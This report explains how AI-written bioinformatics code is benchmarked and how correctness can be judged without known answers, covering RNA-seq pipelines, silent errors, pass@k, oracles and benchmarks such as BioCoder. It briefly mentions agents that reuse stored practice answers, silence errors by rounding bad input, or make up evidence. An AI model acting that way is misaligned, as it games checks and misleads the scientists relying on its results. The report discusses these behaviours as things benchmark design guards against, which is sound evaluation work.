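# Benchmarks for AI-written scientific code, and how to check correctness when no answer is known

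## Background: scientific programs, benchmarks and missing answers

Scientific programs turn measurements into results. They clean the raw data from instruments such as sequencing machines and telescopes, then run the statistics that end up in a paper. Scientists now give a growing share of this coding to large language models (LLMs) and to agents, which are AI models that can run code, read the results and continue over many steps. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) mapped 109 agents or near-agents in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and 28 benchmarks or other resources for evaluating them.

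A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Ordinary code is simple to score in principle, by running it and checking whether the output is right. But for scientific code, often nobody knows the right output. This makes it hard for benchmark builders to score programs, and for scientists to decide whether to trust a finished program's results.

### One pipeline from start to finish

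RNA sequencing is a routine example. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene roughly measures how active the gene is. A laboratory extracts the RNA and converts it to DNA, which is more stable (Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues, 2025, *From bench to bytes*). A machine then reads out millions of short fragments, called reads.

*RNA-Seq workflow* (Love, Anders and colleagues, 2015) works through a real experiment with all its code. The experimenters took four lines of muscle cells from human airways. For each line, they had one untreated sample and one exposed for 18 hours to dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory steroid. They wanted to use these eight samples to find which genes the drug turns up or down.

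The software used to answer it is a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each step's output is the next step's input. It starts from FASTQ files, which hold the letters of every read and a quality score for each letter. Analysts usually check the reads first and trim off the unreliable parts.

Next, the aligner takes the FASTQ files and a reference genome (a standard copy of human DNA) and finds where in the genome each read belongs. It writes a BAM file, which lists the reads with their positions.

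The counting step takes the BAM files and an annotation file, which records where each gene lies. It produces a table with one row per gene and one column per sample. Here the table had 64,102 rows and eight columns, and its first row begins with 679 fragments for an untreated sample and 448 for the treated sample from the same cell line. These two counts can't be compared yet, because the eight samples ranged from 15.2 to 30.8 million counted fragments, and a higher count may only reflect deeper sequencing.

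The statistical comparison takes the count table and a second, small table that records which sample each column represents. Love and colleagues dropped the genes with one fragment or none across all samples, which left 29,391, and analyzed the rest with a package called DESeq2. The package corrects for sequencing depth, estimates how much each gene varies between samples for reasons other than the drug, and fits a model that allows for differences between the cell lines. The output is a table with an estimated change and a p-value for every gene. The p-value is the chance of a change at least that large if the drug had no effect.

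With 29,391 genes, a p-value cut-off of 0.05 would let through up to about 1,470 by chance. DESeq2 therefore also computes adjusted p-values, which limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives in the list. At a rate of 10%, the list had 4,897 genes, 2,647 with increased activity and 2,250 with decreased activity. At 5%, it had 4,070. When Love and colleagues went back to 10% but looked only for genes whose activity more than doubled or more than halved, 204 remained.

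### Crashes and silent errors

Some mistakes stop a pipeline. For example, DESeq2 accepts only non-negative whole numbers as counts, so a table containing decimals produces an error message. Crashes take time to fix, but they alert researchers to the problem before they publish a wrong result. A silent error lets the program finish and give plausible but wrong output, and several such errors are possible in this pipeline.

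If the alignment files call the first chromosome "1" and the annotation file calls it "chr1", the counting step may assign no reads to any gene. The resulting table of zeros is easy to spot. A mismatch between the order of the columns in the count table and the rows in the sample table is much harder to notice, because every number is still a real count and the statistics run as usual on the wrong groups.

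Leaving out one line of code can do as much damage. R, the language DESeq2 runs in, had sorted the labels "trt" (treated) and "untrt" (untreated) alphabetically, and DESeq2 by default compares the last label with the first. Love and colleagues include a line that makes "untrt" the baseline. Without it, the same 4,897 genes would be reported with the direction of every change reversed, and the only clue would be the heading "untrt vs trt".

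A bad fix can also turn a crash into a silent error. DESeq2 needs raw counts because its model uses them to estimate how precise each measurement is. Someone who supplies counts already adjusted for sequencing depth will probably get an error saying that the values aren't whole numbers. Rounding them removes the error message, but the input is still wrong. An agent that runs code, reads the error and tries again has many opportunities to make this mistake.

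Software can execute every step correctly and still perform the wrong analysis. Pham and Hy make this point about workflow engines, the programs that run predefined pipelines. An engine manages the steps and records what happened, but it generally does not determine whether the method suits the biological question.

### How benchmarks came to run the code

The first benchmarks for AI-written code compared its text with a reference solution, meaning existing code that the benchmark treats as correct. They did not run the code. One common measure was BLEU, developed for machine translation, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the overlap in short sequences of words.

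Similarity to a reference solution's text is a poor guide to whether a program is correct. In one problem from HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the program must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. Changing one character in the reference solution can make it use odd positions instead, so that it returns 1. A version rewritten as a loop with new variable names shares little text with the original but still returns 12. Chen and colleagues found the same problem across many programs when they compared BLEU scores, which measure textual similarity to a reference solution. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

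HumanEval scores a program by running it. Each of its 164 problems comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average, which feed the program an input and compare its output with the expected one. The program must pass all of them. Whether the tests catch an error depends heavily on the inputs chosen. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. A program that mistakenly adds up every number in even positions still returns the correct answers for [5, 8, 7, 1] and [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], which are 12 and 9. Only the problem's third example, [30, 13, 24, 321], reveals the error, because the program returns 54 instead of 0.

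Models give different programs on different attempts, so benchmarks need a rule for that too. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. One could generate k programs and look, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark then averages this over all its problems.

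Say a model writes 20 programs for a problem and 5 pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 15/20, so pass@1 is 0.25, the plain success rate. For k = 5 there are 3,003 ways to draw five failures out of 15,504 possible draws, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.194, or about 0.81. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.75⁵, gives 0.76. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased; on average it comes out too low.)

The same 20 programs therefore give the model a score of 25% or 81%, depending on k. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends no single k, but links pass@1 to cases where the user gets one suggestion and higher values of k to cases with several attempts. In science, pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is correct. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt.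 With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick out a working program. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having the tests.

Scores have risen sharply since the first model Chen and colleagues reported on, which solved 28.8% of HumanEval. By September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a much harder set of 500 tasks from real software projects, was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). But a high score on tasks that come with tests is weak evidence of performance on tasks without them. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), found that code generation was reliable but fault detection was weak.

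### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output on a given input is correct, such as HumanEval's unit tests. The difficulty of getting a reliable oracle is called the oracle problem, and people have long complained about it for scientific programs.

Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement of this problem in 1982, in "On Testing Non-testable Programs". Testing theory assumed that a tester has an oracle, meaning a way to recognize the right output. Weyuker argued that this is often unrealistic, and called a program non-testable if no oracle exists or if working out the right output would take extraordinary effort. The central case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already know. The dexamethasone analysis fits this description because nobody had a list of the affected genes to compare with the output.

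"Non-testable" is probably too strong a word, even for these programs. Weyuker and a colleague, Davis, had proposed a partial remedy called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second, independently written version of the program whose output should match that of the first. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong, but matching outputs are weaker evidence that both are right, because two programmers can misread the same formula in the same way.

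*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey of 694 publications by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts the available oracles by where their information comes from. A *specified* oracle rests on a formal statement of what the program should do. Parts of the RNA pipeline have one, such as the formula for adjusted p-values, but no specification lists the genes that respond to a steroid. A *derived* oracle uses other evidence about the program, such as its documentation, an earlier version, a pseudo-oracle, or a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. An *implicit* oracle needs no knowledge of the subject because it catches only behavior that is almost always a fault, chiefly crashes. When none of these will do, a human has to judge the output, which is slow and expensive.

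Crash detection, by definition, misses silent errors. A scientist who knows only that the pipeline ran to the end has used just an implicit oracle.

When no answer is known, an LLM can write the tests or judge the output itself, but its verdict may rest only on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies of this approach and had to add a category for such verdicts, which Barr and colleagues did not have. They suggest asking of any such oracle what one would point to if somebody challenged it. An oracle taken from the existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it can catch later changes but never a bug that is already there. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which tests that a model wrote from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, against 25% otherwise.

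### Ground truth and reference answers

Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict. They add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. It is still useful for distinguishing two ways a real oracle can fail. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Real oracles generally cannot be both. A benchmark with an unsound oracle gives credit to wrong programs, as HumanEval would on the odd-numbers problem if it had only the first two examples. An incomplete oracle rejects correct programs, for example because they round differently from the reference solution.

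In this report, ground truth means the true state of affairs that a program's output is meant to match, whether or not anyone knows it. The reference answer is the output a benchmark treats as correct. Papers often treat the two as the same. For example, *BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on existing bioinformatics software, labels the original functions "ground truth", although they are ordinary research code and may contain bugs.

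The distinction hardly matters for adding up odd numbers, because the problem statement fixes the answer, but it matters a lot for the airway cells. The ground truth there is the set of genes that dexamethasone really affects in such cells. A benchmark builder could store the list of 4,897 genes as the reference answer, but Love and colleagues chose a false discovery rate of 10%, so up to about 490 genes on the list may be false positives. A program that reproduced the list exactly would include any false positives too, and a program that left them out would lose marks.

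This leaves the questions of how benchmark builders can get reference answers they can trust, and what scientists can do when they have none.

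## What counts as a correct bioinformatics program

Someone who calls a bioinformatics program correct could mean any of five things:

1. Running: it gets to the end without crashing.
2. Conventions: it reads and writes data by the rules of each file format.
3. Algorithm: it computes what its documentation, or the task, says it computes.
4. Method: that computation suits the data and the question.
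5. Conclusion: what the user reports follows from the output.

A program can pass any of these and still fail the next. Unit tests like those in HumanEval can check the algorithm at most, but the hardest questions about the airway-cell pipeline concern its method and conclusion.

### Wrong conventions and wrong algorithms

A script that stops because a package is missing fails at the first level. Errors in conventions often produce no error message. For instance, each line of a BED file gives the chromosome, start and end of a stretch of the genome. The format counts bases from zero and excludes the end, while biologists and several other common file formats count from one and include both ends.

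A BED interval of 100–200 covers the bases that biologists number 101 to 200, which is 100 bases. A program that counts from one and includes both ends will treat it as 101 bases and wrongly include a variant (a place where someone's DNA differs from the reference genome) at position 100. The two readings agree about every other position, so only a test at position 100 would reveal the mistake. A test with a variant at 150, or even at 200, would pass.

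A program can also handle its files properly but compute the wrong thing. The BLOSUM matrices, published in 1992, are tables of scores that programs use to search for related proteins. *Reprohackathons* (Cokelaer, Cohen-Boulakia and Lemoine, 2023) recounts that researchers corrected an error in the BLOSUM source code sixteen years later, and that the corrected version performed worse. The original code implemented its algorithm incorrectly but was better for finding related proteins. A benchmark that compared its output with the published formula would fail it, while one that counted the related proteins found using its matrices would rank it above the corrected code.

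### Twenty thousand flawless tests

Suppose a program compares 20,000 genes between two groups of samples, and none of the genes actually differs. The program correctly runs the right statistical test on each gene, then reports every gene with a p-value below 0.05. When a gene doesn't differ, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off. The program will therefore report about 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 genes, all false findings. If the genes vary independently, the standard deviation is about 31, so almost every such dataset would produce between 900 and 1,100.

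The program's algorithm calculates each p-value correctly. Its method is still wrong, because it searches 20,000 genes with a cut-off meant for a single test.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which DESeq2 uses by default for its adjusted p-values. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20,000, and reports the first k genes. For the procedure to report 1,000 genes, the thousandth p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less. Here it would be around 0.05, twenty times too high. With independent genes, the procedure would report nothing in 95% of such runs.

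Even with this correction, the user can draw the wrong conclusion. *ReCount*, a collection of ready-made count tables from RNA sequencing studies, includes two studies that measured 29 of the same people, using very similar types of cells. A paired test on each gene, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, found differences between the studies in 3,633 (28.3%) of the 12,828 genes that had any reads.

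*ReCount* presents this comparison as a way to learn about technical variability. But the two columns could instead be labeled "patients" and "controls", with one laboratory having sequenced all the patients and the other all the controls. The same program would then give a long list of genes that differ, and a user might well report them as effects of the disease. The measurements really would differ, but nobody could tell from them whether the disease or the laboratory was responsible.

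### Differences that are not errors

Two correct runs can also give different outputs, sometimes because the program uses random numbers. A permutation test shuffles the sample labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. If the true p-value is 0.05 and the program does 1,000 shuffles, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.007, so one correct run might give 0.043 and another 0.057. Setting the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, makes the runs identical but no more accurate. Using 100,000 shuffles cuts the standard error to about 0.0007.

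Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for decimals, causes smaller differences. In the standard double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum between processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The resulting difference rarely matters, but it can move a gene on or off the list if the gene's value lies almost exactly on a cut-off.

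Ties are a problem for any list of fixed length. If two genes share the hundredth-best p-value, one correct program may include the first gene in its top 100 while another includes the second. Aligners have a similar problem when a read fits two places in the genome equally well.

New versions of software and annotations can change results much more. An updated annotation may add genes or move their boundaries, so the same reads produce different counts. Each result can be correct for its own version, but mixing versions is a mistake. One of the student groups that Cokelaer and colleagues taught combined a human genome with an incompatible annotation.

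Requiring an exact match would penalize all of these differences. Benchmark builders can instead fix the versions, accept any order among ties, and set numerical tolerances by running a correct program repeatedly and measuring the spread of its results. A single wide tolerance for every output could miss real errors, such as the BED error above, which changes the interval's length by only 1%.

### Many analysts, one dataset

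Much larger differences arise when competent people choose different methods. Several research groups have measured this by giving many analysts the same data and question.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, recruited 70 teams to analyze brain scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine yes-or-no hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. They were told only to work as they would in their own laboratories, and no two teams used the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others, 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

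The teams' cut-offs don't fully explain this. Each team also submitted a whole-brain map of its statistical results before any cut-off. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cut-off method and the same definition of the brain regions to all these maps, the answers still varied about as much.

*Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) did something similar in ecology and evolutionary biology, with 246 analysts in more than 170 teams. Some teams examined whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, using data from an experiment that moved chicks between nests. Others examined how grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings, using surveys of 351 plots in Australia.

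The blue tit teams mostly agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Of 131 usable estimates, 118 showed less growth with more siblings, 93 of them significantly, and only two showed a significant effect the other way. The *Eucalyptus* results were less consistent. Of 79 estimates, 15 showed that grass significantly reduced seedling numbers, 11 showed that it significantly increased them, and 53 were not significant.

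Counting significant results can exaggerate such disagreements. In an earlier study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the standardized estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly every team had found an effect close to zero. A benchmark that scored only statistical significance would have marked many of these teams as contradicting each other.

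#### RNA sequencing and cancer mutations

In 2022, 11 student groups in the master's course that Cokelaer and colleagues run near Paris analyzed the same RNA sequencing data from eye tumors to find genes whose activity differed between tumors with and without a particular mutation. All the groups received the same outline of a workflow, ending in DESeq2. All their pipelines ran, and they still worked when the teachers reran them on a different computer system with a few small changes to the settings, but no gene appeared in all 11 groups' results.

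Some of this came from errors. For example, some groups had the right read counts under the wrong sample names, and several had left out part of the genome. But the groups had also made different choices. Their cut-offs for the adjusted p-value ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. Most set no minimum size of change, but two required an almost threefold change. They also disagreed about which weakly active genes to filter out, and it was unclear whether one sample had the mutation.

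To find out which stage mattered most, the teachers ran every group's count table through the same statistical analysis. Two groups still stood out, but the other nine now agreed on most of the genes. So most of the disagreement had come from the statistics. These were students, though, and professionals would probably have made fewer mistakes in the earlier steps.

Professionals also get different results from the same data. For *A comprehensive assessment of somatic mutation detection in cancer using whole-genome sequencing*, Alioto, Buchhalter and colleagues (2015) sent centers in an international cancer consortium the same DNA reads from a child's brain tumor and from the patient's normal DNA, and asked them to list the mutations found only in the tumor. The 18 lists of single-base mutations they returned had only 205 mutations in common, and the 16 lists of small insertions and deletions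 had only one.

### Is correctness only a convention?

The studies give good reasons to reject the general claim that, once a program computes its algorithm properly, "correct" just means whatever a field has agreed to accept, even though their results might suggest it.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In the brain-imaging study, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses ran opposite to those of most other teams. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that four of the seven had used models that didn't properly separate the response to the size of a possible gain from general activity during the task. Using these models meant answering a different question from the one asked, so they weren't defensible alternatives. In the *Eucalyptus* data, the most extreme estimates came from analyses that used small parts of the dataset, in one case only 18 of 351 plots, or averaged most of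 the detail away. When Gould and colleagues removed the two highest and two lowest estimates, the variance beyond what sampling error would produce fell from 0.27 to 0.01.

Other disagreements come from a vague question. Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The multi-analyst study *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a reanalysis by sociologists who found four different interpretations of that question among the teams. The question didn't specify the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. In the airway-cell data, the list of affected genes shrank from 4,897 to 204 when the question changed from any effect to a more than twofold effect. Both lists can be correct, and the instruction "find the affected genes" doesn't specify which one is required.

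The strongest argument against pure convention is that independent evidence can show who was wrong. Alioto and colleagues had the tumor sequenced to an average of about 300 reads per base, compared with about 40 in the data given to participants. They used the extra data to compile a checked list of more than 1,200 single-base mutations, and compared every submission with it. The submission with the smallest share of false positives was only slightly more precise than two others that found over twice as many true mutations. It's hard to see how a convention could make it as good as those two.

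Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also had reference measurements for their samples in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*. They sent the samples to 45 laboratories, which each used their own procedures, and scored the resulting lists of differing genes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.100 to 0.837. One low-scoring laboratory had produced sequencing data with almost no usable signal. Another had discarded weakly active genes before running the test, and so missed true differences among them.

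Wang and colleagues also ran 140 combinations of analysis software on good data from 13 of the laboratories. How much the choice of software mattered depended on the samples. Among cell samples from two parents and their twin daughters, which are very alike, software choices accounted for 75.1% of the variation in measured gene activity, and real biological differences for 5.6%. In a comparison of brain tissue with a mixture of cancer cells, the figures were 34.0% and 56.7%. Measuring each gene relative to another sample, as most studies do, reduced the influence of the software considerably. Still, a benchmark that uses only very different samples will probably make good and bad pipelines look more alike than they are.

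#### Choices the data cannot settle

Some alternatives pass all of these checks. *A comparison of transcriptome analysis methods with reference genome* tested six procedures for RNA sequencing and found that, among moderately active genes, laboratory experiments confirmed their results at similar rates. Researchers who work mainly on such genes have no strong reason to prefer one procedure, so a benchmark that used one of the six as the reference solution would be enforcing a convention.

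What counts as correct can also depend on trade-offs. In the tumor study, pipelines could find about two-thirds of the mutations without many false positives, but finding more made false positives rise steeply. A researcher who plans to check every candidate may reasonably accept more false positives than a doctor choosing a treatment. Some mutations were also impossible to detect with 40 reads per base, so participants could fall short of the ground truth without making any mistake.

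Expert opinion is not a reliable way to choose between the remaining alternatives. Gould and colleagues had 153 reviewers rate the analyses without relying on their results, usually about four per analysis. The reviewers barely agreed with one another (0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings did not meaningfully predict how far an estimate lay from the average. The ratings were of some use for extreme cases, since dropping every *Eucalyptus* analysis that any reviewer had called unpublishable also reduced the excess variance to 0.01. But this removed 24 of the 79 estimates, and the same rule made no difference to the blue tit results.

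Taking a majority vote can be worse. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the teams' brain maps, they found evidence for four of the hypotheses, including three for which most teams had answered no. The pooled result uses much more information than 70 yes-or-no answers, though it isn't the ground truth either. A benchmark that used the majority answer as its reference would have penalized the teams that agreed with the pooled result on those three hypotheses.

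Pooling has its own weakness, which is that some of the pipelines may be faulty. Running a dataset through many pipelines is called a multiverse analysis, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that it assumes all the pipelines are correct. That is reasonable for measuring how much the choice of pipeline matters, but the four faulty models in the brain-imaging study show that someone has to check the pipelines first.

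So correctness is partly a matter of convention, but less so than the raw disagreement suggests. A benchmark builder should therefore state the estimand, rule out the answers that the evidence can rule out, and accept all the others. Some builders avoid the problem by choosing different tasks. GeneBench-Pro requires a single defensible answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that grades only the answer, regardless of the method.

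### Function, evidence and validation

Pham and Hy instead divide the question into function, evidence and validation. Their July 2026 framework is for agents that carry out whole analyses, and it covers the record of the work as well as the final answer. *Function* is what the agent demonstrably did, such as planning, running tools or repairing a failed step. *Evidence* is the traceable sources behind its actions and claims, including publications, databases and measurements. *Validation* is how thoroughly anyone has tested the result, in five cumulative stages.

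| Stage | What the developers must show | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | A plan or explanation, with no reliable execution | Everything, including whether it runs |
| V1 | A tool or piece of code that ran successfully | The inputs, the method and the conclusion |
| V2 | Enough detail for someone else to replay the computation | The same things, since a replay repeats any mistake |
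| V3 | Scientific checks suited to the task | Anything those checks don't cover |
| V4 | A new experiment on something the agent produced | Any claim the experiment didn't test |

These stages measure how much support a result has, whereas the five levels of correctness describe the program itself. A flawless program would be at V1 if its developers had published only a demonstration. An agent can also reach V3 with a method that suits the data badly, if the checks miss the problem.

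The requirement to replay the computation means that a system with an excellent benchmark score can't reach V3 if its developers haven't published enough detail for V2. This is strict, but it lets other people look for errors in the conventions or the method, which a score alone would not reveal.

Pham and Hy put most of the 109 systems they mapped at V3 and only seven at V4. These counts depend on what each publication reported, so some systems may have had more testing than their stage suggests. V4 is also a narrow standard. If an agent designs a small protein and an experiment confirms its shape, that doesn't establish that the protein binds to its target or works as a drug.

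Pham and Hy recommend that benchmarks check both the answer and how the agent reached it. They would withhold full marks from a correct answer if the agent had skipped a required tool, made up evidence or left a workflow that nobody could replay. They also would not let careful documentation make up for a wrong biological conclusion. The difficulty is deciding which tools to require. If several methods are defensible, requiring one of them will mean rejecting good work, so the required steps need the same scrutiny as the reference answer.

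## Building tests from existing scientific code

Code that scientists already use is the easiest source of reference answers. A benchmark builder removes a function from a working program, asks a model to write it again, and compares the outputs of the two versions. Nobody has to work out an answer by hand, so a small team can produce thousands of tasks. However, any mistake in the old code becomes part of the reference answer.

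### From 1,743 repositories to 2,522 tasks

Tang and colleagues built BioCoder this way in 2023. They started with 1,743 bioinformatics repositories (online folders that hold a project's code and its history), most of which came from the research literature. They filtered these by popularity and community ratings, then reviewed them manually and kept 28, which contained more than 20,000 Python functions and 50,000 Java ones.

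Many functions in these projects have little to do with biology, such as those that read settings or draw windows. To remove them, Tang and colleagues first kept only functions whose code and comments had at least 10 matches with a list of bioinformatics keywords from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 then rated the relevance of each remaining function, and people sorted through what was left. The final set had 1,026 Python functions and 1,243 Java methods.

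These filters select functions for relevance but don't check that the functions compute the right thing. Choosing popular projects helps a little, since more users have had a chance to notice bugs.

A function taken out of a large program usually can't run alone. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote a context file for each one by hand, containing the other code the function needs and markers where the testing program inserts random whole numbers, decimals, text or true/false values. In this fuzz test, the testing program runs the model's version and the original on the same random inputs, up to 1,000 times, and compares the outputs, treating the original's as correct.

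The other 253 tasks come from Rosalind, a website of bioinformatics exercises. Tang and colleagues collected ten test cases for each exercise and accepted an existing solution as the reference only if it passed all ten, a check they did not apply to the repository functions.

Only the public part of BioCoder has test cases. It contains 157 Python functions, 50 Java methods and the 253 exercises, so the scores below are based on far fewer functions than the headline total.

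### BioCoder's scores, then and now

Tang and colleagues tried several prompts that included different amounts of the surrounding code. The table gives the share of Python functions solved on a single attempt (pass@1) for three of the models.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the function | 13.2% | 24.7% | 4.7% |
| The summary and all the surrounding code | 12.7% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
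| The summary and only the code the function needs | 38.4% | 28.8% | 0.1% |

GPT-4's score nearly tripled when it got only the relevant code, but adding all the surrounding code didn't help it and more than halved GPT-3.5's score. The 38.4% in the last row is a score on an easier task, because human annotators had already done much of the work of finding the relevant code, which is part of a programmer's job.

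Tang and colleagues' online leaderboard mixes scores from these rows. According to its caption, all scores come from the summary-only prompt, but GPT-4's 38.4% is from the last row of the table and GPT-3.5's 24.7% is from the first. With the summary-only prompt for both, GPT-3.5 would be ahead on Python.

Tang and colleagues also counted 189,663 outcomes across all models. Of these, 62.0% were programs with invalid syntax, 29.2% crashed while running, 4.6% ran but gave the wrong output, and 4.2% passed. Most of the models were small and weak even for 2023, so these are not typical rates for GPT-4. Of the programs that ran to the end, 52% gave the wrong output.

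Models have improved a lot since then. In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven large models on 154 BioCoder tasks and got scores between 67.5% and 80.5%. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, solved 46.8%. The seven did not include the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the best current score is probably higher.

Better models are only part of the explanation. The 2023 models wrote each function in one go, while those in *POSEIDON* worked as agents that could run their code and try again for up to three hours. Such an agent will fix most syntax errors and crashes, which made up over 90% of outcomes in 2023. The functions have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Wrong output is probably a much larger share of the remaining failures, since an agent gets no error message for it.

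### What agreement with the original proves

Suppose a model's function matches the original on all 1,000 random inputs. If the two disagreed on 0.3% of such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So we can be fairly confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This is useful evidence of equivalence, but the functions may still differ on rare inputs, and matching outputs may reproduce bugs in the original.

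Random tests can miss errors that affect only rare inputs, as the BED interval from the previous section shows. Suppose a program must decide whether a variant lies in the interval 100–200, and the test draws positions at random between 1 and 10,000. A program that misreads the format is wrong only at position 100. The chance that 1,000 random draws include this position is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the faulty program passes about nine times out of ten.

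If instead the original contains the mistake and the model's program is correct, the correct program fails whenever a test hits position 100, while a program with the same bug always passes. Adding a fixed test at position 100 makes this worse, because the correct program then fails every time.

Tang and colleagues ran every reference solution against itself to make sure the tests were reliable. This would catch a function whose output varies from run to run, but not one that is consistently wrong, since its outputs would still match.

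One of their examples shows that a large number of random tests may cover very little. The function comes from UntangleWorms, a part of the image-analysis program CellProfiler, and lists the names of the angle measurements for a worm. Their number depends on the number of control points in a training file. The context file replaces this lookup with a random whole number from 3 to 10, so 1,000 tests repeat at most eight different inputs.

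The lookup in the test also never fails, so the test never reaches the original function's failure branch, which logs an error and returns an empty list. A program without that branch could get full marks. The comparison does catch the model's program in this example, which ignored the number of control points and returned three made-up names. But passing mainly requires following CellProfiler's naming rules, and knowing about worms would help little.

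#### When the original is the right oracle

For some tasks, the user wants equivalence. A scientist who asks an agent to speed up a climate model wants the same results sooner. If the agent also fixed a bug without saying so, the new results would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, with 722 kernels, the short numerical routines where programs spend much of their running time. Each kernel has a reference solution in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and the agent must write a faster version. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to whole applications.

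HPCAgent-Bench takes precautions that would improve most benchmarks that use existing code. It keeps the test inputs secret. The agent can ask for practice scores, which use random inputs from one secret seed, but the final score uses inputs from another, so the agent can't reuse stored answers from practice. The inputs vary in size as well as in value.

The other is to set the tolerance from the arithmetic, since a faster program may add numbers in a different order. Budanaz and colleagues accept an output x if

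|x − x_ref| ≤ atol + rtol × |x_ref|

where x_ref is the reference answer, rtol is a relative tolerance and atol an absolute one. For a sum of ℓ terms, they make atol at least ε × √ℓ × (the largest value in the reference output), where ε is the relative precision of the number format. The square root is there because some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. In single precision, ε is about 0.00000012. For a sum of a million terms, the minimum atol is therefore about 0.00012 times the largest output. If it grew in proportion to ℓ, it would be 0.12 times the largest output, and many wrong answers would pass. Whole numbers and true/false values must match exactly.

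Some test inputs make it impossible to choose a useful tolerance. In single precision, for example, 1,000,000.1 − 1,000,000 gives 0.125 instead of 0.1, because the first number is rounded to 1,000,000.125. A tolerance wide enough to accept this 25% error would also accept many wrong results. Budanaz and colleagues found this problem in some of the older test suites they borrowed from, and in total they repaired the inputs of 201 of the 494 kernels they adapted. Reusing existing code may therefore also require replacing its test data.

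#### Existing code as training material

Zhang, Li and colleagues automated the whole process to train models. Their system took 7,110 public repositories and used one LLM to merge related files into a single script. It kept the scripts that ran without errors and stored their output as the reference answer. It then built 97,659 tasks from these scripts, including some in which the agent must find an error that the system inserted. A second LLM checked each task for scientific validity.

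Three PhD researchers then reviewed a random sample of 600 tasks, and all three approved 95.5% of them. If the sample is representative, at least one reviewer would reject about 4,400 tasks in the full collection. Reviewers can also miss bugs in unfamiliar research code. A model trained on successful solutions to tasks with such bugs may learn to repeat them, since a solution counts as successful when it matches the stored answer.

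### Problems that scientists write

Tian and colleagues relied less on existing code when building SciCode by having scientists write the problem descriptions, reference solutions and tests. The tasks are still drawn from scripts behind published studies, in fields including physics, chemistry and biology, according to Princeton HAL's *SciCode* page.

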